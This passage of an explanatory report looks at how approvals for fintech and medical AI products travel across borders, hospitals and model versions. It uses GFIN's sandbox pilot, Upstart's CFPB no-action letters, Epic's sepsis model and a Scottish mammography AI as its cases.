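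GFIN also gave each firm a lead regulator, which acted as its single point of contact and relayed questions. This moved much of the firms' correspondence onto the lead regulators, who found the load heavy. The third main change was a joint test plan, which put the risks, safeguards and measures of success into one document that all the regulators could discuss. But each regulator still had to approve the plan through its own internal process. The regulators had not settled in advance how they would share data or protect confidential information, and GFIN thinks that agreements on this and on staffing could have prevented delays.

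None of these changes gave applicants a partner, though several had believed that the regulators would find one for them. The pandemic added to the difficulty because regulators who could not meet the firms in person took longer to understand their proposals.

Nine firms reached the planning stage in the spring of 2021, and two of them began live tests that July. The others withdrew or failed to get their plans agreed. (GFIN gives their number as six, although nine minus two is seven.)

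### What the two firms tested

Bedrock AI, a Canadian company founded by language-processing researchers and accountants, makes software that reads companies' public disclosures and flags signs of misconduct or approaching crisis. It ran its test with the securities regulators of Ontario, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec. Canada regulates securities by province, so the test covered four jurisdictions but only one country.

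The regulators tried the tool on sample documents. They reported that it picked out probable warning signs, that its dashboard was easy to use, and that it did in seconds what would take a forensic analyst several hours. GFIN reports no figures for how many sound companies the tool flagged or how many troubled ones it missed. Without those figures, the tool's speed is weak evidence that it is useful, because serious misconduct is rare and most of the alarms could be false, as with a test for a rare disease. The aim of the test also changed. Discussions about how to evaluate the tool led the firm and the regulators to turn it into "SupTech", software for the regulators' own supervisory work. The participating regulators later said they should have discussed the measures of success in more detail before testing began.

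Business Reporting – Advisory Group (BR-AG) is a Polish company that makes reporting software for financial institutions and their regulators. The Bank of Lithuania led the company's cross-border test, and authorities in the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Bermuda approved it to test in their sandboxes. BR-AG used its platform to build a template for reporting climate and other sustainability risks, with separate versions for banks, investment firms and insurers. Testers compared the output with records that had already passed data quality checks, and the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) calls the results promising.

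Six authorities on three continents gave permission for the template to enter a sandbox, but this was not a finding that it was fit for use in their markets. GFIN describes further work to adapt it to particular jurisdictions. Bedrock AI's later move to Australia also involved new development, although the Canadian test probably helped the company get noticed. After contact with the Australian securities regulator, the company won a government grant and worked with the regulator on a disclosure problem. It could then apply for another grant to develop a proof of concept.

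Neither test could reveal much about the safety of consumers abroad, since no consumer used either product. The users were officials and reporting specialists, who are trained to question a program's output and lose no money when it is wrong. The public could still suffer indirectly, for example if a regulator relied on Bedrock AI's tool and missed a fraud. But customers of a payment app or a robot adviser may misread a fee or send money to the wrong person, and then find that nobody on the complaints line speaks their language. Tests like these would never reveal such failures. To measure them, a firm needs to try its product with ordinary customers in each country and record what happens to them.

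The type of product that got through probably reflects who applied and which tests were easiest to arrange. RegTech firms submitted most of the applications, and GFIN explains that their tests were easier to arrange because many participating jurisdictions did not require them to hold a licence. Products used by regulators themselves may also not need a partner bank in every country. The process therefore favoured products subject to few financial rules over more heavily regulated ones such as loans and investments, whose safety abroad matters most to consumers.

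### Different rules or unready firms?

GFIN's record could mean that sandbox approvals don't carry over to other countries because national rules differ too much, or that the rules hardly mattered because the firms were not ready.

For the pilot, the second reading fits better. GFIN saw little interest from fully operational firms and noted that few large or international companies applied. A firm with an unfinished product would have failed even under uniform rules. Differing rules seem to have mattered more in the second round. GFIN describes the wide variation in criteria as a significant challenge for many firms, although early-stage ideas were still arriving. Both accounts come from the regulators, who could more comfortably blame an applicant's business plan than their own procedures.

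The missing partners support both readings. A firm without a partner bank in Bahrain is not ready to test there, but it needs the bank only because a rule requires one, and a neighbouring regulator may not have that rule.

Each regulator's decision on each firm would help show whether firms failed because they were unready or because the regulators' rules differed. Regulators would mostly have turned down the same firms if the firms were unready, whereas differing rules would often have led them to disagree about the same firm. GFIN has published the totals but not these individual decisions. It does mention that some firms that dropped out of the joint process got help through national sandboxes instead, which suggests that at least one regulator found them worth testing when it could decide alone. This is modest evidence that differing rules mattered. It could also simply reflect the effort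 of coordinating, since a regulator short of data analysts may give up on a six-country test that it could have managed at home.

My 80% example assumed that the regulators' decisions were independent, and unreadiness would break that assumption.

All twelve regulators would reject a half-built product, while most of them might accept a finished one with good partners. The fairest test of the rules would therefore use firms that already hold a full licence and serve customers in one country, but GFIN struggled to attract such firms.

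Neither round tested whether one regulator would accept another's approval. Every regulator made its own decision using a shared form and plan, and no firm asked a regulator to accept a sandbox approval it had already received elsewhere. GFIN's results show that joint tests are hard to organise, but they are not evidence that mutual recognition or reliance has been tried and has failed.

### What has followed

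The FCA's account of the network lists no cohort after the first. GFIN's later work includes a three-month "TechSprint" that began in June 2023, in which 13 regulators and a number of firms set out to develop tools against greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating how green an investment is (GFIN 2023). Because the aim was to develop new tools, no regulator had to decide whether a finished product was safe for its public.

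Cooperation between two countries looks more manageable, and Britain and Singapore have made some progress. In the joint statement *10th UK-Singapore Financial Dialogue July 2025* (2025), the FCA and MAS agreed to share innovative AI products and to discuss developments across borders, starting with a showcase in London. That November they announced a partnership on AI in finance. The FCA called joint testing of AI products a key element. MAS was more cautious, saying in a statement reported by TechNode Global that the two regulators "will explore" joint testing as a start. Its chief fintech officer, Kenneth Gay, spoke of "learning from each other's approach to testing environments", according to Fintech News Singapore.

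Firms take part in the partnership through joint events. Rajah & Tann Asia's *UK-Singapore Strategic Partnership*, a law firm's briefing, explains that Singaporean companies apply to join these events and should describe how their product supports safe innovation in both markets. The FCA's announcement contains no commitment to accept a Singaporean test result or licence in place of a British one. A company that appears at a showcase in both cities gains publicity and contacts but still needs whatever permission each country requires.

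The UK and Singapore discussed digital finance again in October 2026, according to MAS's *The UK and Singapore Hold 11th UK-Singapore Financial Dialogue* (2026). In November 2026 the central banks of England, Singapore and Thailand said they had found a way to streamline foreign exchange transactions, PYMNTS's *UK Tests Cross-Border Settlement With Singapore and Thailand* (2026) reports. Their technical experiment concerned settlement, the final exchange of the two currencies, and was planned to use simulated systems, according to *HMT*, a bulletin from the law firm CMS. It does not allow any company to sell anything. In the European Union, where the law provides for joint sandboxes, member states have just agreed common principles for running them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

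Payments made by AI agents are now a good candidate for a joint consumer test by Britain and Singapore. The FCA's AI Live Testing includes such payments. In Singapore, a new Agentic Money Sandbox will let financial institutions test agents that spend digital money within set limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026). The Future of Finance Institute, which is working with MAS, will run it as part of a national programme. If one firm entered the same version of its agent in both schemes, the regulators could agree to count mistaken payments, customer losses and complaints in the same way and publish them by country. They could do this without harmonising their licensing rules, and each could still refuse the product.

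## Upstart's lending model and an approval tied to one version

An approval can go out of date even when the system stays in the same country. The American company Upstart runs a platform on which banks and credit unions make personal loans, using a machine-learning model to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. From 2017 to 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces US consumer finance law, gave the company special treatment. Upstart stayed in the same country under the same regulator, but its model and the economy changed.

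### A promise not to enforce

Upstart had a no-action letter from the CFPB, in which the agency said it didn't plan to act against the company under particular laws. Like many sandbox approvals, the letter covered one firm's novel product for a limited time and required the firm to report results. But it was not a sandbox approval, because Upstart had been arranging loans since 2014 and the letter didn't set up a trial with a fixed number of customers. The CFPB had a separate scheme that it called a sandbox.

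The first letter, which CFPB (2017) issued for three years, concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and some other characteristics. Staff had "no present intention" of recommending action against Upstart under the law, as long as the company followed a confidential compliance plan. The letter covered only the model as Upstart had described it, and staff could revoke the letter if Upstart changed any material feature. They added that the letter was not a waiver or a safe harbour, and was "not intended to be honored or deferred to in any way" by a court or another agency.

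According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the second letter, of November 2020, went further than the first: for three years the CFPB would not bring a discrimination case over the model or use its powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In return, Upstart had to tell the CFPB about any significant change to the model before making it.

### More approvals at lower rates

According to Upstart's application for the second letter, the model used more than 800 variables and was trained on over nine million repayment events. It used an applicant's education and employment as well as income and credit history. It predicted both default and early repayment, and all the lenders on the platform shared it. Upstart had released nine major versions in about six years, or one every eight months. At that pace, a three-year letter would have to cover four or five versions.

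Under the compliance plan, Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one, which used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. Its application gives these results:

| Upstart's model compared with the traditional one | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra approvals, all applicants | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in annual interest rate, all applicants | 3.57 points | 4.79 points |
| Extra approvals, applicants with slightly weak credit scores | 95% | 105% |
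| Reduction in annual interest rate, same group | 5.42 points | 6.93 points |

In 2019, the CFPB published highlights of the earlier results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Approvals rose by 23–29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and the fair-lending tests found no disparities that called for further analysis under the plan. But Upstart ran these simulations itself, on its own applicants and against a comparison model it had built, and the CFPB did not replicate them.

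Upstart argues that ordinary credit scores work worst for people with short credit histories, so its model's advantage should be largest among them. Upstart also reports that the average customer of a large lender has almost 20 years of credit history. A bank with customers like that should expect a gain smaller than 27% if it adopts the model, and the CFPB warned that results may vary with the applicant pool.

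More approvals help borrowers only if they can repay. In its application, Upstart reported that defaults in every recent group of loans had been at or below the predicted level. But the company wrote this in 2020, when emergency government payments were keeping defaults unusually low. Upstart also listed the risk that its model might underestimate how often borrowers would default.

### Eight weeks in 2022

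By March 2022, there were signs that this was happening. S&P Global (2022) reported that an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares because its 2021 loans seemed to be deteriorating faster than older ones. He pointed out that the model had never been through a true recession.

On 13 April, Upstart notified the CFPB of an update that would add many new variables to the model. The CFPB says it needed time to evaluate them. On 24 May, the agency announced that it was closing the office behind the letters and would put less weight on deals with single companies. On 27 May, Upstart asked to cut the letter's term from 36 months to 18, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. That would have ended it on 30 May. The CFPB treated this as a request to terminate the letter and terminated it on 8 June.

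Upstart had told the CFPB that it needed to "respond to the rapid pace of change in credit markets" and would probably make more urgent revisions, according to the order quoted in RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022). In a public statement, Upstart also mentioned the agency's changed priorities and promised to keep testing every model update for fairness before release.

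In the termination order, the CFPB wrote that it "has not endorsed Upstart's model" and had not done the analysis needed to tell whether the model broke the law. By then, Upstart had been sending it quarterly data for more than four years. Because the public might mistake the letter for a finding of compliance, the CFPB thought it could responsibly keep the letter in effect only with more rigorous monitoring. It agreed with Upstart that this monitoring would rule out quick changes.

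In its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), the CFPB complains that outside observers mistook the letter for an endorsement, and that Upstart became a market leader after receiving it even though other companies had similar models. Upstart's shares began trading in December 2020, about two weeks after the second letter. In 2021, banks on its platform made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

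Each side had a reasonable case. A lender that sees defaults rising shouldn't have to keep pricing loans with a model it no longer trusts. But new variables can introduce discrimination, and advance notice helps little if the regulator has no time to examine them.

The same conflict arose that month over an approval from the CFPB's actual sandbox. The approval was held by Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages. The CFPB found evidence that Payactiv's marketing misrepresented the approval as an endorsement, and warned that it might end it. Payactiv then gave up the approval, saying it wanted to make material changes "without CFPB review", according to Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022).

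### How the loans performed

Investors often buy consumer loans in pools, and rating agencies estimate how much each pool will lose. One pool of Upstart loans, worth about $435 million according to the rating agency KBRA, went on sale in March 2022, while the second letter was still in force. Another agency, Morningstar DBRS (2024), originally expected the pool to lose 14.65% over its life. By February 2024, it had lost 21.11%, with more than a third of the balance still outstanding, and the agency raised its forecast to 33.75%. Three pools from 2021 also lost more than expected.

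Those expectations were the rating agency's, but Upstart's own figures also show a miss. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, Upstart's chief executive, Girouard (2022), expected five of the quarterly batches of loans sold to institutional investors to fall short of their target returns and twelve to beat them. Banks, which mostly kept the loans to safer borrowers, were on course to meet or exceed their targets on every batch. He blamed the economy. Government support had pushed defaults down in 2020, and its end in late 2021 pushed them up again for most types of loan.

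KBRA (2026) reported in April that one of the 2021 pools had repaid all its rated notes in full, and KBRA (2026) reported the same of another in May. This is weak evidence about how well the borrowers repaid, because such pools include a cushion that absorbs losses before they reach the noteholders. A pool can therefore repay its notes even if far more borrowers default than anyone predicted.

None of this contradicts the no-action letter, which dealt with discrimination and did not assess the accuracy of the forecasts. Accuracy mattered to borrowers too, because someone who receives a loan based on an optimistic forecast and then defaults ends up with a damaged credit record.

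Upstart responded partly by lending to fewer people. In November 2022, Girouard (2022) told investors in *Upstart Q3 2022* that, because of higher interest rates and greater risk, the company was approving about 40% fewer applicants than it would have a year earlier. A traditional lender would probably have tightened its lending too, so Upstart's model may still have approved more people than a traditional lender would have. But anyone who had planned around 2019 approval rates would have been badly wrong.

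### Which kind of shift?

By Girouard's explanation, an applicant with the same job, degree and credit file was a worse risk once the support payments stopped, which amounts to concept shift.

Upstart (2026) publishes an index that tries to measure this effect. A value of 1.0 means the economy is producing defaults at their long-run average rate, and 1.25 means 25% more. Suppose the model predicts a 10% default rate for a group of borrowers when the index is at 1.0. If the index rises to 1.5 after they get their loans, about 15% will default, although nothing in their applications has changed. To calculate the index, Upstart adds the calendar date to its model as a variable and measures how much of the risk the date explains beyond the other variables.

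The method's weakness is that the date also picks up any other change the model's variables miss, such as a change in who was borrowing. Girouard counts almost two million loans for 2018–2021, so the 1.3 million from 2021 were about two thirds of the total. Growth that fast may have brought in people who were riskier in ways their applications didn't reveal. Upstart replies that its thousands of variables control for such differences, but outsiders can't check this without the loan data.

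Prevalence shift would also fit much of the evidence. If defaulters became more common but looked the same as before, every applicant's odds of default would rise by the same factor. If the odds doubled, a 5% risk of default would become about 9.5%, and a 20% risk would become about 33%. The model would still rank the two borrowers correctly, but it would charge both too little, especially the riskier one. This matches the better results of the banks, which held the safer loans.

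Girouard reported that the model still separated good risks from bad, about five times as precisely as a standard credit score. However, his figures combined four years of loans, so they can't show whether the model's ranking of borrowers held up in the worst batches. If only the overall level of risk was wrong, Upstart could have corrected it by raising every forecast, but it would have needed a new model if the ranking had failed as well. The published figures show that borrowers' risk changed in a way the model had not predicted, and the timing makes the economy the most likely main cause, but the figures don't show how much of the change was due to each kind of shift.

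The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) describes an earnings call in which Upstart executives admitted that a later version, Model 22, "overreacted" to economic signals in 2025 and turned away borrowers. Shareholders sued in April 2026, alleging that the company had misled them about the model. The loans have done better recently, and Upstart (2026) told shareholders that the eight quarterly batches before the last quarter of 2025 returned an average of about seven percentage points more than US government bonds.

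### What the fair-lending monitor found

The CFPB hadn't analysed whether the model discriminated, but the law firm Relman Colfax did. It tested the model as an independent monitor under a December 2020 agreement between Upstart and two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The two organisations feared that using education data would disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their average admission-test scores.

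The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was acting as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, though its method couldn't rule out that combinations of variables were doing so. Differences in interest rates were too small to cross the monitor's threshold, but the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. Relman Colfax stresses that such gaps are common in credit models and don't in themselves violate the law.

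This can be consistent with the results from the first letter because the two tests measured different things. Under its compliance plan, Upstart checked whether its model produced larger disparities than a traditional one. The monitor compared approval rates between groups and looked further if one group's rate was below 90% of another's. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 27% more of each, or about 51% and 41%. The Black approval rate is 80% of the white rate under both models, so the new model doesn't increase the disparity by that measure, but it still falls below the monitor's 90% threshold.

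Under US law as the monitor applied it, a lender whose model causes such a gap may have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative if one serves its business equally well. The monitor identified a likely candidate, but it and Upstart could not agree on what "equally well" means. Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, give or take one point, and the alternative scores 79.4. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within the existing model's margin of error. Upstart would measure the difference between the two models directly, and if it was 0.6 points with little uncertainty, would reject the alternative as less accurate. Upstart argued that investors on its platform are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that under a standard that strict, lenders would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model.

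National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations and called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge". Upstart also says its own method can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

The dispute was partly about a version of the model that Upstart had updated before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor therefore recommended a way to test future versions instead of recommending the alternative it had found. Even with full cooperation and access to the data, an independent team could not test the model as fast as the company changed it.

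### An approval that expires in place

The second letter was due to last until November 2023, but that date had little to do with how long the evidence behind it would remain valid. Government support ended about a year into the term, and the model was due for major changes a few months later. If Upstart had frozen the model, the letter would still have covered it, but its forecasts would have become less accurate. An update could make the forecasts accurate again, but the earlier fairness results would then have come from a different model.

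A better approval might have let Upstart raise or lower all its default forecasts together without waiting, and required a CFPB review only for new variables. The company would still have had to report approval rates by group soon afterwards, because even a uniform change can affect groups unequally. American regulators already allow something similar for medical software through predetermined change control plans, which set out in advance the changes a company may make.

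According to ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022), the CFPB let its no-action letter and sandbox policies expire in September 2022, saying they lacked transparency and had not encouraged innovation that benefits consumers. It issued new versions in January 2025. Under the new policy, a letter would last two years but would lapse automatically if the firm materially changed its product without approval. The CFPB would not give a letter to only one firm on a given topic, and recipients could not advertise their letters.

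These policies addressed much of what had gone wrong with Upstart, but they lasted only four months. In May 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew both along with many other guidance documents. CFPB (2025) said it would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. As of 2026, Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still lists both as rescinded, and there is no sign of a replacement.

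The law behind Upstart's letters has also changed. In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with the new rules due to apply from 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion on special purpose credit programs* (2026). A lender that had kept its 2020 model unchanged would now need to check it against different rules.

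## A sepsis alarm and a breast screening system in new hospitals

Upstart updated its lending model faster than an outside monitor could test it. In hospitals, software more often stays the same for years but runs on patients and equipment that its developer never saw. Researchers have measured the consequences for two products, one that warns of sepsis and one that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Neither case involves a sandbox approval. Hospitals adopted the sepsis model on its developer's evidence, without a sandbox test or a regulator's clearance, and the researchers who tested the mammography software ran it on stored images.

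### An alarm that runs on hospital records

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body's organs start to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses.

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model is a formula that uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert if the score reaches a cut-off chosen by the hospital. The formula's inputs include whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

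Epic told customers that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had no part in building it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met either a federal surveillance definition or a combination of diagnosis codes and physical signs, which gave 2,552 cases (7% of stays). The model's AUROC was 0.63.

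At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The burden is much heavier if staff reassess a patient every time the score passes 6, looking for sepsis that will begin within four hours. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* puts that at 109 patients for each case. (It also gives 15 instead of eight for the simpler policy of one alert per patient.)

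### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low cut-off suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

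The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the low AUROC, because the AUROC covers every possible cut-off. The cut-off of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two thirds it already missed.

The 183 patients are a better argument for the alarm, because they had sepsis, the model flagged them, and they hadn't received timely antibiotics. But about 40% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, roughly 680 people, didn't get timely antibiotics either. The alarm is meant to catch patients whom doctors are slow to treat, and the model flagged about one in five of them, 183 of roughly 870.

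Several differences could explain why Epic measured 0.76 or more and Michigan 0.63. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The hospitals also had different patients. Later studies varied one of these factors at a time.

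| What varied | What stayed the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital (nine of them) | The original model | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Which scores counted, by time | The original model, one hospital, one definition | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| The definition of sepsis | The revised model, the same patients | 0.85 to 0.94 |

The nine-hospital study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In very sick patients, sepsis may be hard to tell apart from their other illnesses. The model's AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with sepsis rates around 12%, and 0.72 at the hospital with the lowest rate, 4%. But even the best result among the nine hospitals was below Epic's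 lowest figure, so a difficult mix of patients can't fully explain the shortfall.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) returned to the Michigan hospital and used data from 77,582 stays to test how the timing of the scores affected the AUROC. It was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment.

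Part of the fall occurs because the score responds to doctors' own orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and raises the score. The model then looks accurate, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. The record also contains less information early in a stay, which explains another part of the fall. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 over the same step, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. This roughly suggests that scarce early data accounts for more than half of Epic's drop over this step, and reliance on doctors' suspicions for the rest.

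This suggests that local testing is not enough by itself. A hospital that tested the model on its own patients, but counted all the scores until discharge, could have measured 0.87 and concluded that Epic had understated the model's performance.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the revised model on 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition behind a federal quality measure, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one used for national surveillance. The median onset under these definitions was 5.8, 4.1 and 1.7 hours after arrival, respectively. The model appeared to do better under definitions that dated onset later, so some of the apparent effect of definition may again be due to timing.

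Timing therefore seems to account for the largest part of the gap, followed by patient mix. At a single hospital, timing changed the AUROC by more than the difference between Epic and Michigan. Nobody has measured exactly how much each factor contributes, and the results for definitions come from a different version of the model.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the outside tests of the original model and got an average AUROC of 0.65. That average includes eleven sets of results but fewer hospitals, because nine sets come from the nine-hospital study and the other two both come from Michigan, over overlapping periods. The variation between hospitals is probably more useful to a buyer than the average.

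### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single weighted formula with a large set of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. More importantly for portability, each health system can train this version on its own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had all trained it locally.

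| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same patients, the original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84, lower than the new model at every site. The new model still performed reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

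The third row of the table shows why a hospital can't copy another's settings, even when both have already trained the model on their own patients. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's 14, its staff would face many more false alarms.

Michigan's 60% also excludes some sepsis cases. The new version isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a cut-off that catches 60% of the rest catches only 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients may have been so plainly ill on arrival that no alarm was needed.

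Because all four systems had trained the model locally, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local training and how much from the new design. An alert may also look correct only because it prompted doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, which the definition of sepsis depends on. However, sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which is some evidence against this.

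Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently, so that no clinician saw a score. Excluding scores from after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures hardly changed their AUROCs. But excluding scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC for the research definition from 0.89 to 0.75. At the best-balanced cut-off, the model caught 82% of cases a median of 3.4 hours ahead, but it flagged a fifth of all encounters, and 11% of those flags were correct.

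It isn't yet clear that the sepsis alarm helps patients. One before-and-after study of the original model found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is looking for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment hadn't improved. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

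### Scottish mammograms after a software upgrade

In the Scottish case, the AI itself didn't change. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product on about 56,000 past screening visits. The University of Glasgow identifies the product as Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, and the screening service as NHS Grampian's. The AI scores each set of images, and a score above the cut-off means it would recall the woman for more tests.

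The human readers had recalled 5.0% of the women. With the cut-off that came with the product, the AI would have recalled 47.7%. After de Vries and colleagues reset the cut-off using local data, the AI's rate fell to 13.0%.

A second problem was that the AI's recall rate roughly tripled after the service upgraded the software on its mammography machines partway through the period. De Vries and colleagues had to set a separate cut-off for each software version. With those cut-offs, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancer the service had detected, and 47 of 138 women whose cancer was found only after a clear screening result. The second result is encouraging, though further tests at the time might not have found those cancers.

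An upgrade can have this effect through the covariate shift described earlier, even if the women and the AI stay the same. The machine's software turns the X-ray detector's raw signal into a picture by adjusting contrast, sharpening edges and smoothing out noise, and the AI receives only that picture. If new processing makes normal tissue look a little more like the tumours in the AI's training images, scores go up, and a fixed cut-off flags more women.

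A hypothetical example shows when a new cut-off solves the problem. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for women with cancer have the same spread around a mean of 2.5.

| | Healthy women recalled | Women with cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade, cut-off 1.64 | 5% | 80% |
| All scores rise by 0.6, same cut-off | 15% | 93% |
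| All scores rise by 0.6, cut-off 2.24 | 5% | 80% |
| Only healthy women's scores rise by 0.6, cut-off 2.24 | 5% | 60% |

If every score rises by the same amount, the AI still ranks the women as it did before, and a higher cut-off fully restores its performance. If the upgrade raises only the healthy women's scores, they overlap more with the scores of women who have cancer. A higher cut-off then returns the recall rate to normal, but the AI misses twice as many cancers as before.

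The last two rows look the same from the recall rate alone. A service can reset that rate within weeks because it needs only the scores of recent images, not diagnoses. With 1,000 images, it can set a recall rate of 5% to within about one and a half percentage points. But the Scottish data contained about eight cancers per 1,000 visits, far too few to tell whether the AI finds 80% of cancers or 60%. Confirming that it still finds cancers requires data from many more women and years of follow-up to identify the cancers that screening missed.

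The upgrade also shows a weakness in approvals tied to a version, such as Upstart's no-action letter. The AI's version number stayed the same, so an approval for that version would still have looked valid while recalls tripled. Kheiron might not have known that anything had happened. A weekly count of recalls would have revealed the increase quickly, because in a clinic that screens 360 women a week, the number recalled would jump from about 18 to 54.

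### Screening trials since then

Later studies have found the same sensitivity to equipment. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms and found that its performance differed considerably between three types of machine. The mammograms included only 130 cancers in total, so the figures for each machine are probably imprecise.

 

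*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. The AI caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and cleared almost as many healthy women. The researchers then ran it on live images at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The AI's scores had shifted, so they had to reset the original cut-off despite the good results from the first five services.

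The most favourable evidence comes from programmes in which radiologists use AI but still make the decisions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But the radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the result.

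A Swedish trial removed that doubt by randomly assigning 100,000 women. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and it highlighted suspicious areas. According to Human Progress' *AI use in breast cancer screening cuts rate of later diagnosis*, women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancer diagnoses in the following years, which suggests screening had caught more cancers in time.

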